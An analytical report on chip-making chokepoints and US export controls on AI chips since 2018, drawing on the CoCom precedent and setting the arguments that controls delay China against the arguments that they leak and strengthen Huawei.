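# Chip-making chokepoints and the record of export controls on electronics

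## What chip export controls are and what they are meant to do

Chip export controls are laws that forbid firms from selling certain semiconductors, or the machines and software for making them, to certain foreign buyers without a government licence. The United States has increasingly applied them to China since 2018, with partial support from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms build much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Since October 2022 the controls have mainly targeted compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and very few firms can make those chips.

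Because chip-making is so concentrated, some researchers and officials see chips as a way to influence AI development. They call this compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or knowledge of who has it, to shape who develops AI and how. This report examines whether the concentration of chip-making gives that idea a sound basis, and how well export controls on electronics have worked, from CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology exports to communist states between 1949 and 1994, to the controls of today. Neither question can be usefully answered without the other. A government can use a map of suppliers to see which sales it could refuse, but not to predict whether a refused buyer will give up, wait, smuggle or build a factory. Buyers have done all of these in the past, but in industries with different numbers of suppliers, so applying those cases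 to AI chips requires knowing how the chip industry is structured now.

### From design to data centre

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. GPUs suit AI because the core of AI work is multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU can do many multiplications in parallel (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

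Such a chip begins as a design from a company such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China, whose AI chips are called Ascend. These companies' engineers have to place tens of billions of transistors, so they depend on electronic design automation, software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a physical layout and checks it for errors. The layout then goes to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

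Inside the foundry's factory, or fab, machines build circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Deposition tools lay down a thin film, lithography tools project a pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etching tools cut the pattern into the film, and inspection tools look for defects. Repeating this cycle for dozens of layers takes months. Each generation of the technology is called a node and has a label in nanometres. The label no longer measures any real length, but a smaller number means newer, denser chips. The newest nodes in volume production make up the leading edge. Making leading-edge chips economically requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method can print some of the same features if the fab exposes a layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

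The processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, in data-centre GPUs since 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double, so memory increasingly limits the performance of the whole device.

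Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. It has become more important because a lithography tool can expose only a limited area at a time, and GPU designs have reached that limit. Nvidia therefore joined several pieces of silicon into one GPU for its 2024 Blackwell generation. Making smaller pieces also increases the share that work. The finished units go into servers, and a data centre operator links thousands of them with fast networking so that they can work on one model.

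A chokepoint is a step in this chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can block or monitor what passes through it. US rules now apply to nearly every step, including the data centre at the end.

### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any of these four facts can mean that the exporter needs a licence.

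The first of them turns on a list of goods with technical thresholds. For AI chips the central measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the length in bits of the numbers involved

Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the 16 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, the main threshold for export controls has been a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance relative to their area.

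Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy BIS uses to review applications. For most of 2022 to 2025, AI chips bound for China faced a presumption of denial. Compute Law Blog explains that this meant BIS rejected an application unless the exporter could show truly unusual circumstances. Under case-by-case review, an exporter that meets set conditions has a real chance of approval. The buyer can matter more than the product. Exports to foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence that BIS often refuses, sometimes even for ordinary goods.

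Most AI chips never pass through the United States, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In an example from Compute Law Blog, the seller needs a licence from BIS for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, from a design drawn with American software, for a customer in China. The rule's reach depends on the chokepoints, because Washington would lose both its legal authority and its practical leverage over a fab that could do without American tools and software.

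### US controls on China since 2018

The early measures targeted single companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty. The department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei could still order chips of its own design from TSMC, so BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in May and August 2020 to cut off that supply.

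On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting individual companies to restricting the capacity of a whole country. New rules required licences for advanced AI chips going to any buyer in China, for equipment going to Chinese fabs that worked at advanced nodes, and for help that American citizens and residents gave those fabs. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls since then as a gradual expansion, "albeit in fits and starts", meant to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models.

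Part of that expansion came from BIS revising its thresholds after chip designers worked around them. The 2022 rule caught only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400 but plenty of memory. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a companion rule covered more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for them beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. From November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply AI chips to any firm headquartered in China, wherever the firm took delivery.

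In December 2024, BIS extended its controls further up the chip supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, and the same package controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. BIS also added about 140 organisations to the Entity List.

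The most ambitious measure, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came a month later. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have set up worldwide licensing of AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and a new control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

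Policy on individual chips then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which in practice stopped its sale to China. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, submit the chips to third-party testing in the United States, and check their customers, including for remote access. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that loosening the rules cut the performance gap between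 restricted and unrestricted chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

While the government loosened the terms for chips entering China, it tightened them for chips that Chinese firms use elsewhere. A company in China can rent time on processors in another country without importing anything. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Some had thought the end of the AI Diffusion Rule suspended it. The larger step was a rule of 19 November 2026 that addresses "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

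That rule requires a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites. That equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of a large training cluster. The requirement also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already has, and operators who were serving such customers above the threshold before November have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster lists several further changes:

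- Exporters need licences to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though qualifying US-headquartered companies there are exempt.
- Foundries must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips when the designer lacks approval. They now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.
- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

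All of these are regulations, which an administration can rewrite with little warning, as the H20 affair showed. Three bills before Congress would write parts of the policy into law. As introduced in April, the AI OVERWATCH Act would prohibit exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licenses other advanced chips, according to FDD Action (2026). The version now on its way into the annual defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment in China, after giving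 the allies 150 days to align their own rules.

None of the three was law in early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' defence bills in October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had got only as far as committee. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures. According to Faisal, this was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach them to the defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass a final text.

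### Denial and oversight

A government can use a chokepoint for denial, which keeps chips from a rival, or for oversight, which allows their export but tracks them or sets conditions on their use. The Blackwell ban in the OVERWATCH Act is an example of denial. The tracking in the Chip Security Act is a form of oversight, although its immediate purpose is to help enforce denial by revealing where smuggled chips end up.

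Many measures combine the two. The AI Diffusion Rule denied chips to adversaries but offered most other countries a quota of computing power. BIS explained in its guidance that a data centre company could obtain a separate allocation, or be exempt from the country quota, by qualifying as a validated end user. Such a company had to accept security conditions in return. The H200 policy of January 2026 similarly allows supply to China on condition of testing and customer checks.

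Denial and oversight conflict over time, because oversight reaches only those who keep buying, and denial gives buyers a strong reason to look for another source. They also require the industry to stay concentrated for different lengths of time. Denial can succeed in a few years if those years are decisive, whereas a system for governing AI through chips would need the chokepoints to last for as long as anyone relied on it.

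A licence requirement can end up denying access even when nobody chose to deny it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including allied governments. The order covered models rather than chips, but a cloud provider that does not know who its customers are faces the same difficulty.

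### Four measures of success

People who disagree about whether export controls work often have different aims in mind.

**Stopping a rival** is the most demanding aim. It means that the target never obtains the capability, or doesn't obtain it while it matters. This requires every adequate supplier to refuse to sell. It fails if the target can buy an equivalent product from a supplier outside the controls (foreign availability) or replace the import with a product of its own (domestic substitution).

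**Delaying a rival** is a less demanding aim. The usual measure is the lag, the number of years between a product's first delivery in the leading country and that of an equivalent in the target country. A performance gap can be converted roughly into years by multiplying the number of doublings in the gap by the time the leader takes to double performance. At the doubling time of 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, their 23.6-fold gap represents about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap about two and a half. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A lag is also weak evidence that a control worked, since the target might have trailed anyway. The control's effect is the part of the lag that would not exist without it.

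**Raising a rival's costs** is an aim that export controls can achieve even when the rival gets everything it wants. The rival may pay smugglers a premium, use more electricity to run a larger number of weaker chips, or spend public money on fabs that have to discard much of their output. This leaves it with less money and fewer engineers for other things. How much that matters depends on how rich and determined the rival is.

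**Keeping a lead** depends on how fast both China and the United States advance. In September 2022, three weeks before the October rules, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit on the chips China may buy helps even if it is never tightened. With performance doubling every 1.43 years, the best chip improves about elevenfold relative to that limit in five years. But controls can also slow American firms, which pay for research partly out of sales abroad. A control that slowed China by two years and American industry by three would be a success if judged by delay, but it would shrink the American lead.

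## The case that a concentrated industry can be controlled

Supporters of chip controls argue that, of everything an AI developer needs, compute is the hardest to hide or copy and the easiest for a government to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They find four properties that distinguish compute from the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). Their claim is about what governments could do. They cite the 2022 US controls as a sign that compute governance already happens, but say they are not calling the policy wise or effective.

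### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs so much of it in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. The building can cover several football fields, and the owner needs permits and a large power connection. Satellites can find most such sites, though an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. A government that finds a data centre still does not know from that which models run there.

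Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. But once someone has downloaded data or an algorithm, the original owner cannot take it back, and further copies cost almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

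Regulators can quantify computing power by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and connections. The US thresholds for total processing performance rely on these measurements. No one could write a similar threshold for talent, because measures such as citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. A few firms dominate design, fabrication and EUV lithography, and newcomers cannot add capacity quickly. Sastry and colleagues say this strengthens the other three properties. A regulator can count chips as they leave a handful of suppliers instead of searching every data centre. Shutting out a buyer takes the cooperation of only a few sellers, whereas in a market with fifty, a single defector could supply the buyer. When most customers use a few product lines, one set of technical thresholds covers nearly all of them.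 Steel is also physical and easy to weigh, but it has too many producers for any government to decide who gets it.

Controls on AI chips can also leave most electronics unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips overall.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two developments that could undo their argument. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability each year, and developers may learn to split training across many small sites. They argue that controls will stop restricting a fixed level of capability as it comes to need less compute, but that whoever has the most compute will still produce the most capable models, as long as scaling up keeps improving them. On this reasoning, controls can preserve a lead but cannot keep a rival below a fixed level for good. The paper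 also warns that denial encourages China to build its own supply chain.

### Hubs and the states that control them

A political science theory set out in *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why concentration gives power to only some governments. It describes the world economy as a set of networks of companies and institutions, linked by their dealings with one another. Newcomers tend to connect to those that already have many links, because doing so is cheaper, more useful or a better way to learn. A few therefore grow into hubs that everyone else depends on. Firms build these hubs for profit, but a state with authority over one can use it to coerce others.

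A state that controls a network's hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. With chips, these correspond to oversight and denial.

Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions.

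To use a hub this way, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give it orders. With the internet, US agencies could collect data from American companies, but the United States had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. The oil market has so many sellers that it has no hub to control. For chips, BIS and the foreign direct product rule provide the institutions. Jurisdiction is harder because important hubs are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, and Farrell and Newman expect that states sharing control of the hubs will have to coordinate.

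Advocates of the controls apply this theory to chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a critical study, describes them as seeing Chinese dependence on imported chip technology as "a potent weapon". The theory fits chips imperfectly. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so a rival network is of little use until many banks move together, whereas a Chinese fab that made good AI chips would be useful to Chinese buyers even if nobody else bought from it. Those buyers depend on imports mostly because the chips are hard to make. Software comes closer to a true network effect, since programmers have built years of work on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who leaves Nvidia has to replace it. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, even takes semiconductors as evidence that countries cannot easily weaponise supply chains.

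Farrell and Newman themselves expect this kind of coercion to become less effective the more it is used, because states stay in a network only while leaving would hurt them more than staying. They note that the American ban on ZTE in 2018 appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

### Why a few years might matter

Because the leverage may not last, its value depends on what a government can gain from it in the meantime. The strategic argument is that AI development needs so much compute that even a short delay puts a country at a serious disadvantage. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference mainly by buying more chips.

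The conversion of performance gaps into years also works in reverse. If two countries follow the same path of growth some years apart, the follower's shortfall is:

leader's compute ÷ follower's compute = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Delay is most valuable when compute is growing fastest. If compute doubles every six months, a two-year delay leaves the follower with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute, compared with a quarter if it doubles every year.

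Barath Harithas develops the point in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs and cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but he doesn't think national totals are decisive, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. By pooling smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips, it could already match clusters of 100,000, and perhaps later ones of several hundred thousand. In his view, this approach fails once competing requires millions of chips, and the purpose of the controls is to raise that number, not to create "a perfect embargo".

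If Harithas is right, the controls should look weak at first and become more effective later. His argument is therefore hard to test early, because a strong Chinese model in the first few years would not count against it. It also assumes that training will keep requiring ever larger clusters, and he lists ways China might avoid needing them, including distributed training and algorithms that use less compute.

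Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told a House committee in April 2026 why even a temporary lead over a rival might matter a great deal. He expects AI systems at some point to speed up their own improvement meaningfully, and says the first country to reach that point will gain "a compounding advantage that may never be closed". On that view, delaying a rival by two years at the right moment could decide which country stays ahead. If AI improves more gradually, the delay gives the leader two years of advantage and little more.

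Former officials make a similar case that relies less on a single threshold. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee that compute is likely to be the decisive factor. Feith said Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. These figures compare individual chips and don't cover how many each country can make. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January that selling H200s to China would damage the American lead. The testimony, which FDD (2026) also published, quotes Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, as saying that "the main bottleneck is production capacity".

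Supporters of export controls have disagreed about which products to withhold. Before the 2022 controls, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed denying China advanced chipmaking tools while broadly permitting chip sales for peaceful commercial use. China would then still depend on imported chips, and the allies would keep some influence over how it used them. The Biden administration chose to block the most advanced chips as well.

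Gregory Allen explained that choice in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). A ban on chips alone would send Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, so the October rules also restricted design software. Designers might then use pirated software and a Chinese fab, so the rules restricted chipmaking equipment. China might try to build that equipment itself, so the rules restricted American components for it. Each restriction was meant to block a way around the previous one, which works only if the allies hold a chokepoint at every stage. Allen also expected the administration to keep the performance thresholds fixed, which would widen the gap over time.

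### The Cold War precedent

Supporters can also point to CoCom. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry, calls it the longest case study of high-tech export controls in a contest between great powers and concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Galeev is a doctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and Sastry is also the lead author of the 2024 paper on compute.

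Galeev and Sastry have large reservations. CoCom rested on no treaty, and of its 17 members only the United States controlled re-exports. Western firms wanted Soviet customers, and governments overlooked most evasion, even when it involved strategic goods. They say the embargo also unintentionally made the Soviets skilled at smuggling and at copying foreign computers. These problems arose in conditions they consider nearly ideal, with the world already split into two blocs. Today China sells to export markets, can retaliate by restricting materials such as rare earths, and recruits engineers from leading foreign firms, while Washington has to assemble its coalition with the race already under way.

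Later in the same article they call CoCom's results "mixed", which seems to conflict with the verdict that it worked. Both can be true if CoCom slowed the Soviet Union but did not cut it off completely. Even then, Soviet planning may have caused some of the slowdown. They describe Soviet agencies competing for the same IBM computer, a problem the embargo did not cause.

### Shutting a rival out, or slowing it down

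The strong claim is that controls can shut a rival out of advanced computing. Allen's 2022 paper comes closest to it, describing a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" that aimed to push Chinese chip-making below the level it had already reached. Allen approved of the policy, but in the same paper he predicted that China would not give up and called the controls fundamentally unilateral. Alperovitch's argument that a temporary lead becomes permanent also leads to the strong claim.

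The modest claim is that controls can delay a rival at an acceptable cost. Harithas makes this claim, and the historical case supports nothing stronger. Feith and Pottinger want to keep or widen a lead, which delaying a rival can achieve. Allen had moved towards the modest claim by December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he told a Senate subcommittee that the controls were flawed but had contributed significantly to American leadership in AI.

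That testimony also defends the modest claim against the objection that controls speed up domestic substitution. Allen answers that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment for making them. Allen concedes that controls made Chinese leaders and firms keener to replace American tools, but that does not mean they can. As for lost sales, the finance chief of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told investors in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on global demand for wafers, wherever fabs produce them. If China cannot buy an advanced tool, a fab elsewhere will need it. This argument applies better to toolmakers than to Nvidia, whose Chinese customers can turn to Huawei.

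None of these writers sets out the modest argument step by step. It needs seven premises:

1. The most capable AI systems require very large amounts of compute, and the requirement keeps growing.
2. A few firms control steps in chip-making that China cannot replace within the years that matter.
3. The governments with authority over those firms agree on the controls and keep enforcing them.
4. Smuggling, loopholes and rented compute give China much less than the frontier requires.
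5. China's own chip production also falls well short, even with any extra growth that the controls provoke.
6. Chinese developers cannot make up the shortfall with better algorithms or by pooling the chips they have.
7. The resulting delay is worth more to the United States and its allies than the lost sales, the retaliation and the loss of influence over a customer that no longer buys from them.

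The strong claim holds only if leakage and domestic production stay negligible indefinitely, or if the delay lasts until the leader can no longer be caught. The modest claim can hold despite considerable smuggling and some Chinese success in making chips, but smuggled and domestic chips add up. Leakage that would matter little on its own could supply the rest of what a laboratory needs if it already gets most of its chips from Huawei.

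## The case that controls leak, widen and strengthen the rival

Most critics of chip controls accept that frontier AI needs a great deal of compute and that few firms can make the chips. They doubt that governments can run the controls well enough, for long enough, to gain much from them. Some also argue that the controls are strengthening the industry they are meant to hold back.

### Why a small yard grows

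Biden administration officials described their policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies of military value and ordinary trade in everything else. A short list is easier to administer, and foreign firms and governments are more likely to go along with it when they lose little business. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues from CoCom's history that three pressures lengthen such a list.

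Controls tend to widen partly because civilian and military industry are hard to separate. In 1976 a Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, recommended controlling the know-how for designing and making advanced products, rather than just the products. But the same know-how serves civilian and military users, so the change blurred the distinction that a selective embargo depended on. The study even favoured controls on commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. China has an explicit policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology, so American officials struggle to call any Chinese customer purely civilian. Blaine Luetkemeyer, then a Republican congressman, took this reasoning to its extreme when he said, "We've got to stop everything going to China."

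Substitutes make the line even harder to draw. In Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, an interview with both scholars, Mastanduno recalls that American officials wanted to control personal computers as well as supercomputers, in case the Soviets could link enough of them to get close to a supercomputer's performance. The allies replied that shops on every street corner sold personal computers. AI chips raise the same problem. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's downgraded H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That is expensive but possible, which gives regulators a reason to lower the threshold.

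Foreign policy adds a second pressure, because export controls are a convenient way to respond when a rival does something objectionable, whether or not the goods have anything to do with the offence. Presidents Carter and Reagan used them after the trial of the Soviet dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. The United States responded this way even to a minor crisis in 2023, when it put six Chinese aerospace organisations on the Entity List after a Chinese spy balloon crossed its territory. Mastanduno expects that if China moved against Taiwan, there would be political pressure to deny it "almost everything possible".

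The third comes from domestic politics. An official who approves a sale that later helps an enemy can expect a scandal, but if he blocks a harmless sale, usually only the exporter complains. In the 1980s this encouraged the Defense Department to keep controls on personal computers that anyone could buy. Today politicians of both parties compete to look tough on China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanding on 3 December that any door through which advanced chips reach China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, then asked why the government had let Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put national security at risk for profit.

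The record since 2022 mostly fits this account. Lind and Mastanduno, writing in 2025, thought the yard would probably grow further under the second Trump administration. It has grown for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, but it shrank for chips sold into China in January 2026, when BIS began to consider H200 sales case by case. Exporters' lobbying and trade bargaining can evidently outweigh the three pressures for a time. Washington reversed its restrictions on the H20 and on chip design software in 2025, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Mastanduno says the allies objected because the United States had asked them for restrictions and then made its own side deal. A coalition may find it as hard to accept a list that both grows and shrinks as one that only grows.

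### Leaks, and what the buyer can do with them

A longer list gives the same officials more licences to review and gives more firms a motive to evade the controls. American officials told CSIS researchers that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while exposing it may take years. Lind and Mastanduno also quote Allen as saying that firms look for loopholes every day, whereas the government has managed "one update per year". Even Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips leak. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told the senators he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, submitted to the same hearing, "No company alone can stop smuggling."

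Export controls leak more for some products than for others. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, is sceptical of the controls but says they may work for chipmaking equipment. These machines are heavy, made in small numbers, and hard to install and maintain without help, while chips are small and made by the million. Leaks can also occur at the chokepoint itself. According to press reports cited in the paper, Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million pieces of silicon for Ascend processors before TSMC discovered the deception.

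Lind and Mastanduno's second lesson concerns how well a rival uses leaked technology. The Soviet Union acquired a lot of Western technology but used it poorly, because its factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little from trying anything new. British exporters of chemical equipment had to expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. Chinese firms, by contrast, face competitors, sell abroad and have spent decades learning from foreign partners. China now accounts for about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of lithium-ion batteries. The same number of smuggled machines should therefore help China more than it would have helped the Soviet Union.

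This also makes CoCom a weaker precedent for supporters of the controls, since China lacks the planned economy that held the Soviet Union back. But solar cells and batteries are imperfect evidence about chips, because neither industry depended on a machine that only one firm could build, the way leading-edge chip-making depends on ASML's EUV tools.

### Partners with less reason to agree

The third lesson is that coordination among suppliers is difficult. CoCom's members quarrelled even though they belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. When the United States extended its sanctions over the Polish crisis to European firms, European governments told those firms to ignore the sanctions and honour their Soviet contracts.

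China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. The Netherlands, home of ASML, faces no direct Chinese threat. No standing body sets common rules that take effect on the same date. The United States negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese fabs used the delay between American and allied announcements to stockpile DUV lithography machines.

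The United States can threaten reluctant partners with the foreign direct product rule. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to their restrictions only "under significant duress". Such coercion also gives foreign firms a reason to remove American parts from their products. After Washington tightened satellite controls in the late 1990s, the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

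### A reply from the critics themselves

Lind and Mastanduno do not recommend abandoning controls. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Mastanduno says the restrictions are worth the effort if governments keep the list short and expect only a modest contribution to staying ahead. Lind adds that slowing China is useful provided the United States uses the time for research, skills and better regulation. Their article cites the judgment of Philip Hanson, a scholar of Soviet trade, that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. It also cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of export controls that the controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

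Much of the modest claim still holds. If a government needs only two to five years, the CoCom record is encouraging. But the article undermines the hope of using chokepoints for decades.

Supporters can also reply that a growing list is not in itself a sign of failure. If each restriction closes a way around another, as in Allen's account of the 2022 rules, some growth is maintenance. But a short list leaves substitutes uncontrolled, while a list long enough to cover them costs the allies more business, and neither side has solved this dilemma. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks it is fatal, writing in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that compute chokepoints "cannot work without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into the controls.

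### A captive market for Huawei

The other criticism is that the controls strengthen China's chip industry even if they keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country. Chinese AI firms that preferred Nvidia must then buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier. Their money pays for that supplier's research and factories, and their programmers adapt their software to its chips. The supplier improves until it can compete abroad. Meanwhile, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for its next generation of chips.

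Huang, the best-known advocate of this view, has an obvious commercial interest in it, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. In May 2025 he told reporters that the controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). That October he put the share at zero and said, "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," as quoted by Ma (2025) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*.

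Huang repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026, warning in remarks prepared for two House committees that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks and said the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Amodei has an interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want those chips.

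People with less at stake than Huang make similar arguments. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that a company cannot plan a billion-dollar business around a chip that the next administration may ban, so it has reason to switch to a domestic supplier even while the American product is still legal and better. He accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects but says that "delays are not the same as strategic success". Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute whose supporters include corporations.

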